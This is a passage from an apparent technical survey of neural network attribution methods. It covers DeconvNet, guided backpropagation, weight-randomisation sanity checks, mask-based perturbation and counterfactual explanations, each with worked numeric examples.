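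*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) writes the three rules as one formula with two settings, one for the forward test and one for the backward test. Implementations must also choose where to apply the modified rule, so two maps with the same name may come from different calculations. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests both methods with every ReLU modified and with only those in convolutional layers modified.

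### Networks without max-pooling

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because their network shrinks its grids with convolutions of stride 2 instead of max-pooling, so it has no switches for a DeconvNet to use. The network has about a sixth as many parameters as Krizhevsky and colleagues' network, and its one-guess error on ImageNet was close, at 41.2% compared with 40.7%.

A DeconvNet can still run on such a network. In the first three layers, it produced clear pictures of the patterns the filters detect, but in higher layers it produced no sharp or recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues explain that a unit in a high layer responds to many different arrangements of pixels, so no single pattern can represent them all. The method needs information from a particular image to select one.

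Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) make the same point about the rules themselves in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. Apart from the value at which the trace starts, a DeconvNet uses the image only through the switches. Without them, every remaining step would depend only on the weights and the backward signal, so tracing the same unit for a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a car would give the same picture, except for its brightness.

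Guided backpropagation solves this by replacing the switches with the pattern of ReLUs that were active on the forward pass. This pattern depends on the image.

To compare guided backpropagation with the DeconvNet, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides in their trained network with two-by-two max-pooling, which gave the DeconvNet switches to use. Guided backpropagation still produced much clearer images. The comparison was not entirely fair because the network had been trained without pooling, so they repeated it on a network trained with pooling and got the same result. Grün and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation produced the sharpest images of the methods they tried on VGG-16.

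These judgements were made by eye on few images, and a sharp picture can be a poor explanation. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) found in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that both methods produce almost the same map whichever class they explain, which suggests that much of the detail comes from the image. They included the two methods only as sanity checks, and tested them only on a convolutional network because their other model, a transformer, lacked the ReLUs that the rules modify.

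### What dropping negative signals hides

The most direct loss is evidence against the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives a small network that shows this:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)).

At the input (3, 1), the output is 1. If x2 were 0, the output would be 2, so x2 lowers the output. The gradient is (1, −1). In both the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, the signal reaching the ReLU around x2 is −1, so they set it to zero and return (1, 0), which makes x2 seem irrelevant. In an image, x2 could be a region that makes "dog" less likely.

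These methods can still put negative values on pixels, because no ReLU follows the final filtering step. For the network from the first section, y = 3 · ReLU(2·x1 − x2), all three rules give (6, −3) at (1, 1) when the signal starts at 1. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) is therefore slightly too strong in describing the methods as unable to identify negative influence. They lose the negative signals that have to pass through a ReLU on the way down, which in a deep network affects every layer but the lowest.

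Samek and colleagues add that without these signals, no formula connects the numbers in a DeconvNet map to the class score. The total can also change from layer to layer, so a few large signals can dominate the map. They suggest that the DeconvNet's rule may help it capture larger parts of an object because it changes smoothly with the signal, while the gradient's rule switches abruptly between blocking and passing a signal when a unit's input crosses zero. However, the DeconvNet's switches still change abruptly when a different position in a block has the largest value.

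### The running example

A DeconvNet can also discard positive evidence. In y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), both inputs raise the output by suppressing a unit that lowers it. The backward signal starts at 1, and the minus sign in front of the ReLU turns it into −1. The DeconvNet then replaces this negative value with 0, so the attribution at (1, 1) is (0, 0).

The gradient is also (0, 0) there, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this is only because of saturation, so the gradient is nonzero at smaller inputs. The DeconvNet and guided backpropagation give (0, 0) at every input because the signal passed back to the ReLU is always negative.

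The result also depends on how the network happens to compute the function. For non-negative inputs,

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

has exactly the same output. Here the DeconvNet passes the signal of 1 through the ReLU on the left and drops the −1 that reaches the other, which gives (1, 1) at every input. So the same prediction can receive (0, 0) or (1, 1), while the gradient at (1, 1) is (0, 0) in both versions.

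*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses cases like this to argue that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation break the sensitivity axiom, which requires a feature to have a non-zero attribution if changing it alone from the baseline changes the output. In the running example, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes only x1 and raises the output from 0 to 1, yet the DeconvNet gives x1 an attribution of 0. The paper's main text explains the violation by saying that both methods pass a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit was active on the forward pass, which is true of guided backpropagation but not of Zeiler and Fergus's DeconvNet rule. The appendix applies the correct rule, and the conclusion still holds.

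## Do these maps show what the network has learned, or only the image?

A DeconvNet picture depends on the neuron where the trace starts and on information recorded during the forward pass, such as the pooling switches. Zeiler and Fergus treated the pictures as evidence about the neuron. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested this by keeping the recorded information fixed and changing the starting point. They traced back through AlexNet from the most active neuron in a layer, from a randomly chosen neuron, and from a random positive mixture of all the neurons. The pictures barely changed, especially for deep layers.

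The neuron still indirectly influences Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, because they traced only the nine images that excited it most. A reader can learn something about the neuron from those images alone, and the tracing adds less than the sharp pictures suggest.

Mahendran and Vedaldi reported the same result for gradient maps and for a hybrid that works like guided backpropagation. They compared the maps by eye on a few images, which shows where a map is bright but can easily miss changes in individual values. Later measurements support their finding for the DeconvNet and the hybrid, but not for gradient maps.

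### Recovering an image from random weights

A small example shows how a map can reproduce the image without any learning. Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (3, 1), and a layer has eight filters that point in evenly spread directions:

(1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1), (1, −1).

For the patch (3, 1), only the filters (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1) give a positive output, so the ReLU sets the other four outputs to zero. The four active filters add up to (3, 1), the same as the patch. The exact match is a coincidence, since a patch of (4, 1) would activate the same four filters. But active filters always point within 90 degrees of the patch, so their sum tends to point towards it.

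Suppose the score for class A weights the four active filters by 1, 1, −1 and −1, in the order above, and the score for class B uses the opposite signs.

| | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Class B | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) |

The two gradients are exact opposites. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights, and both of its results point in nearly the same direction as the patch, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.95 (1 means the same direction).

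In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel turn this intuition into a theorem. They assume a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. Every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c, and there are many filters. For a patch y, filters w_i and output weights v_i, the map is proportional to

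Σ_i h(v_i) · w_i, summed over the filters with w_i · y > 0,

where h(v) is v for the gradient and max(0, v) for guided backpropagation. The proof has four main steps:

1. With many filters, the sum is close to the number of filters times an average. Since v_i and w_i are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages.
2. Among the active filters, the components at right angles to y cancel. Counting inactive filters as zero, the average filter is c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖, a shortened or lengthened copy of the patch.
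3. The average of h(v_i) is c/√(2π) for guided backpropagation, because it keeps only positive weights. For the gradient it is 0.
4. Guided backpropagation therefore returns a positive multiple of each patch. Putting the patches back in place gives approximately the whole image, provided that the patches have similar lengths ‖y‖. The gradient gives random noise.

The class affects only the weights v_i, and averaging removes its influence.

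A DeconvNet without max-pooling also gives noise, because it uses inactive filters as well as active ones, and the average of all the filters is 0. Max-pooling selects the largest output in each block. Inactive units output 0, so the switches point mostly to active units, and the DeconvNet behaves much like guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference between the two methods explains the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet pictures.

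The number of filters needed grows with the size of each filter. For three-by-three filters over three colour channels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected unit covers the entire image, so far more units are needed. In one of their tests, a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units reproduced a small image less accurately than a random convolutional network with 64 filters.

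### From random to trained networks

Nie and colleagues extend the theorem to deeper random networks, but their argument for trained networks is looser. Trained filters no longer point in all directions. Many in the first layer detect edges, so a patch without edges activates few of them and disappears from the map. Later layers remove other patches. The resulting map is a partial copy of the image, which can look like a careful selection of the important parts.

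To explain why this copy hardly depends on the class, they compare the weights entering two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. They find that the two sets of weights have very similar histograms and infer that tracing back from either neuron gives almost the same map. That inference is weak, because two neurons can have the same distribution of weights but have the large ones on different inputs.

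Their experiments give better support. They compared maps for two randomly chosen classes in VGG-16, using 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both a trained and a random network. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two maps stayed almost the same.

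In another test, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers had trained or random weights, as long as the convolutional layers were trained. When only the first convolutional layer was random, the map became blurry. So the map reflects some of what the network has learned, but mainly the patterns its convolutional layers detect rather than how its last layers choose a class.

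In trained networks, these methods recover the input only partially, and the evidence against them is mostly experimental. Deng and colleagues therefore overstate the theorem when they describe it as proof that the methods only recover the input and do not reflect the network's decision-making.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove a similar result for one hidden layer without assuming normally distributed weights. The result holds whenever the weights favour no direction, and they extend it to other methods that filter out negative signals. In VGG-16, maps from random weights of this kind aligned with the image about as well as maps from normally distributed weights. Maps from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favour some directions, aligned significantly less well. Maps from the trained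 network resembled the image less than maps from the random one, which fits the idea that training removes parts of the copied image.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned the same concern into a test for any attribution method. They compute a map for a trained network, replace some or all of its weights with random numbers, and compute the map again. If the two maps are alike, the method is of little use for finding faults in what the network has learned.

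In the cascading version, they randomise the top layer first, then the top two, and continue until no trained weights remain. In the independent version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others intact. They applied the tests to three main kinds of network:

- Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 blocks;
- a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images;
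- a fully connected network trained on the same two sets.

They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels' values, one with the values' signs and one without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns of brightness, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To check these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and all four gave values very close to 0.

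Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, so both methods passed the test. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps from these two failing methods did not change, however much of the network they randomised.

Part of that result came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the code had kept both kinds of map identical when the randomisation reached the early layers. With a different implementation, guided backpropagation still failed for the later layers. The corrected result agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that the early layers affect the map.

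Gradient × input and integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the input, gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized. The maps also still resembled the originals when measured by rank correlation without signs, SSIM and the edge measure. But the rank correlation with signs fell to about 0 almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

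Much of the resemblance comes from the image, because both methods multiply by it. For example, if four pixels have values of 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8 and gradients of 2, −1, 1 and −2, the products are 0, 0, 0.9 and −1.6. With new random gradients of −1, 3, −2 and 1, the products are 0, 0, −1.8 and 0.8. Both nonzero products have changed sign, but a picture of the absolute values still shows the same two pixels against a black background. Adebayo and colleagues saw this most clearly on images such as MNIST digits, where most pixels are 0.

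Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, suggest the problem may extend further. They consider attributions that satisfy completeness, give zero to features the function does not depend on, and assign to a sum of functions the sum of their attributions. For smooth functions, they prove that such an attribution equals gradient × input, with the input measured from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the function also cause only small changes in the attribution, they can bound the remainder using the function's curvature. This bound may be too loose to be useful for ReLU networks, whose slopes change abruptly. In the running example at (1, 1), gradient × input is (0, 0), so the remainder must account for the entire total of 1.

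### Randomising the labels

In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained networks on this data until accuracy on the training images exceeded 95%. These networks could only memorise the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains how a normal network recognises digits should therefore look different for a network trained this way.

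| Method | Top layers randomised | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changed | Map changed, but still marked most of the digit |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, object still visible | Signs changed, digit still visible |

The digit in the guided backpropagation map would look like a convincing explanation to someone who did not know the labels were random. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network or training data, yet its output looks strikingly similar to some of the maps.

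They also show how convolution alone can produce edges in a map. In a network that applies one three-by-three filter, a ReLU and a sum, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform region, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

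### Why later layers can lose their influence

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in a wider group of methods, including several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn. One common form, the z⁺ rule, passes each unit's share down only to the inputs that raised that unit's value, so each layer multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries.

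Suppose every layer has two units and the matrix

A = [0.8 0.3; 0.2 0.7],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The table follows a signal that starts entirely at one unit or entirely at the other.

| Layers passed | Start at unit 1: (1, 0) | Start at unit 2: (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.800, 0.200) | (0.300, 0.700) |
| 2 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.450, 0.550) |
| 4 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.563, 0.438) |
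| 8 | (0.602, 0.398) | (0.598, 0.402) |

After eight layers, both signals approach (0.6, 0.4), so the starting point hardly matters. If the two units stood for "cat" and "dog", their maps would be almost identical.

Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. Each column of the product is a mixture, with no negative amounts, of the columns of the matrix nearest the input. It therefore lies between them, and every further multiplication narrows the range. In the limit, the product has rank one, so it can be written as C = cγᵀ for two vectors c and γ. For any starting signal v,

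C·v = (γᵀv)·c.

The starting values affect only the size and sign of the result, and rescaling the map for display removes the size. The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles.

Matrices with negative entries can avoid this narrowing. With B = [1 −1; 1 1], the two starting signals become (1, 1) and (−1, 1) after one layer, and (0, 2) and (−2, 0) after two. They stay at right angles after any number of layers.

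The theorem concerns an infinite product, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how fast the narrowing happens in real networks. They sent pairs of random signals back from the final layer and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, using 200 images and three networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For most of the modified methods, the similarity reached at least 0.99. Even in a six-layer network, the z⁺ rule gave a median above 0.999999. In VGG-16, the rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image were almost indistinguishable.

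Several methods avoid this problem. The ordinary gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all keep negative values. The basic LRP rule also avoids it in networks with only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, because there it equals gradient × input. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, and methods that only alter the input send no signal backwards.

DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a baseline, was the only modified backpropagation method to pass the tests run by Sixt and colleagues. It handles positive and negative contributions separately but lets them mix at each layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, its signals converged as the theory predicts, which is good evidence that DeepLIFT passed because it mixes negative values with positive ones.

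Using the basic LRP rule for the fully connected layers and a converging rule for the convolutional layers only partly solves the problem. In VGG-16, randomizing weights then changed the maps, but mostly by making whole regions brighter or darker. The details within each region stayed much the same.

The theorem does not cover DeconvNet or guided backpropagation, because their extra ReLU on the backward signal makes the calculation nonlinear. For those methods, Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues' theory. Zheng and colleagues prefer one explanation for both groups of methods, and argue that the rank-one account wrongly implies that no change to the top layers can affect the map. When they deleted most of the top weights instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. But this experiment does not refute the theorem, because deleting weights can create zero columns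 or columns at right angles, which the theorem excludes.

### The choice of task

Maps for a trained network and a random one can also look alike because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. The correct map for the trained network should mark that digit, but a random network may respond to it too, since the image contains nothing else. The similarity would then reveal little about the attribution method. The same problem arises with ImageNet photographs that show one centred object.

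Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image of a digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

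They also placed two photographs side by side, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to a chosen group of classes. The trained network's maps marked the espresso, while a random network's maps marked both pictures. Guided backpropagation passed these tests as clearly as the gradient did.

This rules out the broad claim that guided backpropagation maps are independent of the network. It is compatible with the finding that the maps hardly depend on the class, because Yona and Greenfeld compared networks with different training, while Nie and colleagues compared two classes in the same network. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps for simple tasks, without a measure of similarity across many images.

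The order of randomisation also matters, because randomising only the top layers leaves the image's activations in the layers below unchanged. According to Zheng and colleagues, Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that top-down randomisation tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so units with large activations still contribute strongly. Binder and colleagues also found that this test ranks methods differently from tests that hide the highest-rated pixels.

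Zheng and colleagues doubt that large activations explain the insensitivity. They traced maps from the largest 10% of activations in a layer and from the smallest 10% that were not zero. The maps differed in the lower layers but not in the higher ones. Zheng and colleagues also list proposed fixes to the randomisation test, including processing the maps differently before comparing them and averaging over samples to reduce noise.

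### What a pass or a fail establishes

If a map fails this test, it barely depends on the randomised part of the network, at least for the images and measure used. If randomising that part changes the network's predictions, the map cannot explain how that part contributed to them. The map may still be useful for other purposes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where simple local features may be enough and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

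Sometimes a map is right not to change. Suppose the running example becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2·x1 − x2).

At (0.3, 0.2), the gradient correctly changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1). At (1, 1), both networks are saturated, so the gradient is (0, 0) in each. Guided backpropagation gives (0, 0) in all four cases, so it does not reflect the change at (0.3, 0.2). A test using only the input (1, 1) would not distinguish the two methods.

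Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, not that it marks the right features. A program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would also produce a completely different map after every randomisation. The gradient passes too, despite its problems with saturation and noise. Researchers still sometimes draw the stronger conclusion. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the layers of an image classifier changed its maps considerably, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

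## What is the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction?

A method can change some of the input features and run the network again, instead of tracing a signal back through it. Anyone can check the answer by feeding the altered input to the network.

A large enough change will alter almost any prediction, so researchers look for small ones. Let k(x) be the class that the network predicts for the input x. The task is to find the change r that

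minimises d(x, x + r) subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x),

where d measures the distance between two inputs. The answer depends on the network, but also on the choice of d and on which changes the search allows.

### From a linear score to a deep network

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when f(x) = w·x + b is positive. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the smallest change by ordinary Euclidean distance:

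r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

A linear score f falls fastest in the direction opposite to its gradient, w. Moving the input x by t·w changes the score by t·‖w‖². The score is zero at the boundary between the two answers, so reaching it requires t = −f(x)/‖w‖², and any further step in the same direction changes the prediction.

The system in the first section answered "yes" when 2·x1 + 0.5·x2 was above 6. At (1, 10), f = 7 − 6 = 1 and ‖w‖² = 4.25, so r is about (−0.47, −0.12). Its entries have the same four-to-one ratio as the gradient's, so a saliency map would rank the features the same way. But r also depends on how far the score is from the threshold, which doesn't affect the gradient.

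The smallest change depends on how distance is measured. If d is the sum of the absolute changes, known as the L1 distance, the best solution is to lower x1 by 0.5 and leave x2 alone. Minimising Euclidean distance tends to produce small changes to many features, while minimising L1 distance tends to produce larger changes to a few.

DeepFool applies the linear formula repeatedly to a deep network. At each step, it computes the score and gradient at the current point and moves to where the linear approximation reaches zero, stopping when the predicted class changes. With more than two classes, it compares the current class with each of the others and moves towards the one whose approximate boundary is nearest, along the difference between the gradients of the two classes' scores. The search is greedy, so it may miss the smallest change, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it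 produced smaller changes than two earlier methods.

The smallest change that alters a prediction always compares two classes. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the question "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?", and a smallest change can only answer the second kind of question.

The running example is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). Suppose that both inputs must stay between 0 and 1 and that the system answers "yes" when y is at least 0.5. At (1, 1), setting either input alone to 0 leaves y at 1, so both have to change. Their sum must fall from 2 to 0.5, and the smallest Euclidean change lowers each by 0.75, to (0.25, 0.25). Any further reduction changes the answer to "no". DeepFool could not find this change because the gradient at (1, 1) is zero, so its formula would divide by zero.

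### Covering part of the image

Occlusion tests changes to the input without using a gradient. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the prediction stayed "pomeranian" for most positions. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the prediction became "tennis ball".

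Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether the network recognised the object or only its surroundings, and their three published examples suggest that it recognised the object. In a photograph of a car, the class probability depended most on the wheel, even though the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the car.

Unlike the gradient, occlusion makes large changes to the input, but only to one region at a time, so it can miss evidence that appears more than once. In the running example, it gives (0, 0), because the output stays at 1 when only one input is removed. A bigger square may help if the two pieces of evidence are close together. Otherwise the search has to cover combinations of regions, and 100 regions have about 10³⁰ of them.

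### Optimising a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a good combination with gradient descent. A mask m gives each pixel u a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a constant colour, noise or a blurred copy. Let Φ(x; m) be the altered image and f_c the probability of class c. Their "deletion game" minimises

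λ · Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f_c(Φ(x; m)).

The first term is a charge for every deleted pixel, and the second is the probability that remains. A "preservation game" looks for a small region that is enough to keep the prediction, by minimising

λ · Σ_u m(u) − f_c(Φ(x; m)).

The two games can have different solutions. The table applies them to the running example at (1, 1), with λ = 0.1, y in place of the probability, and 0 as the replacement value.

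| Mask | y | Deletion objective | Preservation objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 |
| Keep only one | 1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The deletion game removes both inputs, while the preservation game keeps one, and either would do equally well. The starting point also matters, because y is flat near the full image and gradient descent on the deletion objective would stay there. Fong and Vedaldi start from a mask that blurs a central circle just large enough to remove 99% of the score that a complete blur would remove. Starting this way would give the right answer in the running example.

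With only these two terms, the search tends to find intricate masks that confuse the network without hiding the object. The full deletion objective is therefore

λ1 · Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + λ2 · Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖^β + average of f_c over small random shifts.

The second term penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring mask values. The shifts of up to three pixels stop the mask from relying on exact alignment with the image. The mask has only 28 by 28 values, which the method enlarges and smooths. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, Fong and Vedaldi used λ1 = 10⁻⁴, λ2 = 10⁻², β = 3 and 300 steps.

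For an image labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask unexpectedly removed a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and the training images for this class appeared to contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, another attribution method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

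Fong and Vedaldi also drew boxes around the regions that each method rated highest and blurred the contents. Their method needed the smallest boxes on average to suppress the prediction by 80% to 99%. This test favours their method because it is close to what the method optimises. The method's best error at finding whole objects was 43.1%, compared with 41.7% for gradient maps. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected it to do especially well at this, since the smallest region that matters may be only part of an object.

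### Fixing the size of the region

The values of λ1 and λ2 influence the mask, but no principle determines them. Probability, area and smoothness have different units, so a mask made with one setting is hard to compare with a mask made with another. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fix the area in advance. For each fraction a of the image, they look for the smooth mask of that area that keeps the class score highest:

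m_a = argmax f_c(Φ(x; m)) subject to area(m) = a.

They then take the smallest a for which the score reaches a threshold, usually the score of the full image.

To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values and compares them with the ideal list. For five pixels and an area of 40%, the ideal list is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with sorted values (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) has a squared difference of 0.10 from it. A heavy penalty on this difference pushes the mask towards the right area and values of 0 or 1.

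If m_a is the true maximum, no smaller smooth mask can reach the threshold, so a single mask carries information about many others. But the search cannot guarantee this, because it uses gradient descent on a complicated function and tries only six areas.

For 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images, a larger region never gave a lower score than a smaller one. Fong and colleagues conclude that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. However, they compared only regions smaller than the smallest sufficient one. If 5% or 10% of an image was already sufficient, there was nothing to compare, so the image automatically counted toward the 98.45%.

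They also checked whether the highest point of each map lay on the named object. With VGG-16 on a standard set of photographs, it did in 88.0% of cases for their method, 86.6% for Grad-CAM and 76.3% for gradient maps. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did better than their method, at 90.4% to 88.9%.

### Sufficient regions and destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, name the two kinds of solution. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification by itself, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

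Their example is a photograph of seals. The sufficient region contains part of one seal's face, with whiskers, and the classifier is over 90% confident in "seal" when given only that region. The destroying region is much larger because it has to remove every seal. Similarly, in the running example, either input is sufficient, but both must be removed to destroy the prediction. When evidence is redundant, you can infer little about one kind of region from a map of the other.

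Dabkowski and Gal look for a mask M that does both jobs:

L(M) = λ1·TV(M) + λ2·AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(x; M)) + λ3·f_c(Φ(x; 1 − M))^λ4.

TV measures the mask's roughness and AV its average value. The logarithm rewards keeping a region that is sufficient for the prediction, and the last term penalises any class probability that remains when that region is removed. The method trains a second network to produce masks instead of solving this optimisation for each image. That network can process more than a hundred images per second.

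For GoogLeNet, the masks located objects with an error of 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's method and 46.3% for a box that always covers the centre of the image. The lower error does not show that the masks follow the classifier's evidence more closely, since the masking network can learn to find objects on its own. Early in training, it masked the dominant object regardless of the requested class. Dabkowski and Gal corrected this by sometimes requesting a class that was not the true label and rewarding an empty mask. They acknowledge that the masking network may have its own biases.

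### Features that guarantee the prediction

A mask replaces the hidden pixels with one particular filling, such as a blur, so researchers who want a guarantee use a stricter definition. A set S of features is sufficient if every allowed input that agrees with x on S receives the same prediction as x. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls such a set minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient.

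To find a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, a program can start with all the features fixed and try freeing them one at a time. Each time, a verifier, a tool that proves statements about neural networks, checks whether the features that are still fixed guarantee the prediction. If they do, the program leaves the freed feature out of the set.

The order of removal affects the result. Suppose a system outputs "yes" if A is present, or if B and C both are, and all three are present. Then {A} and {B, C} are both minimal, but only {A} is the smallest possible. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes these two standards. Finding the smallest set is harder because it requires comparing different sets, and checking even one can take a lot of computation. With 20 free features that are each on or off, there are more than a million inputs to check.

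The range of the free features matters too. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) considers small neighbourhoods of the input, unlimited ranges and replacement by a baseline. In the running example, with the threshold at 0.5, the answers are:

| Values the free features may take | Minimal sufficient sets at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of their actual values | The empty set |
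| Anything from 0 to 1 | {x1} and {x2} |
| Any number, including negative ones | {x1, x2} |
| Only the baseline, 0 | {x1} and {x2} |

The empty set in the first row is correct, since no input that close to (1, 1) changes the answer, but it does not explain why the answer is "yes". A larger neighbourhood gives a more informative explanation but includes inputs that might never occur in practice.

### Counterfactual explanations

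Someone who has been refused a loan may care more about what would have changed the decision than about which features were sufficient for it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed it. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. Such an explanation requires no understanding of the model's internal workings.

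To find a counterfactual x′ with a desired output y′, they solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

In practice, they minimise the objective for a fixed λ, then raise λ and repeat until the output is close enough to y′. They run the search from several random starting points, which can produce different explanations.

Their preferred distance is an L1 distance in which each feature has its own scale:

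d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k.

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical distance of its values from their median. A feature that varies widely across the data can therefore change more for the same penalty. The L1 form keeps most features unchanged, which makes the explanation short.

One test used a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and race. A prediction of 0 is average. For a student with a prediction of 0.54, Wachter and colleagues searched for the nearest data that would give 0:

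| | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Nearest by squared Euclidean distance | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Nearest by scaled L1 distance | 3.7 | 32.4 |

A GPA of −1.6 is impossible. GPA has a much smaller range than the LSAT score, so without scaling, a huge change in GPA counts as small. The L1 version gives an explanation the student can understand: with an LSAT score of 32.4, the prediction would have been average.

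For two Black students in the same data, the nearest counterfactual changed the exam score and also changed their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the same network used it. An unchanged feature in a counterfactual is therefore not evidence that the feature is irrelevant to the prediction.

These explanations also treat features as if each could change independently. A higher income might require a different job, which may be a separate feature. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because building a correct causal model is difficult, and because a simple counterfactual can still help someone find an error in their data.

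### When the smallest change is invisible

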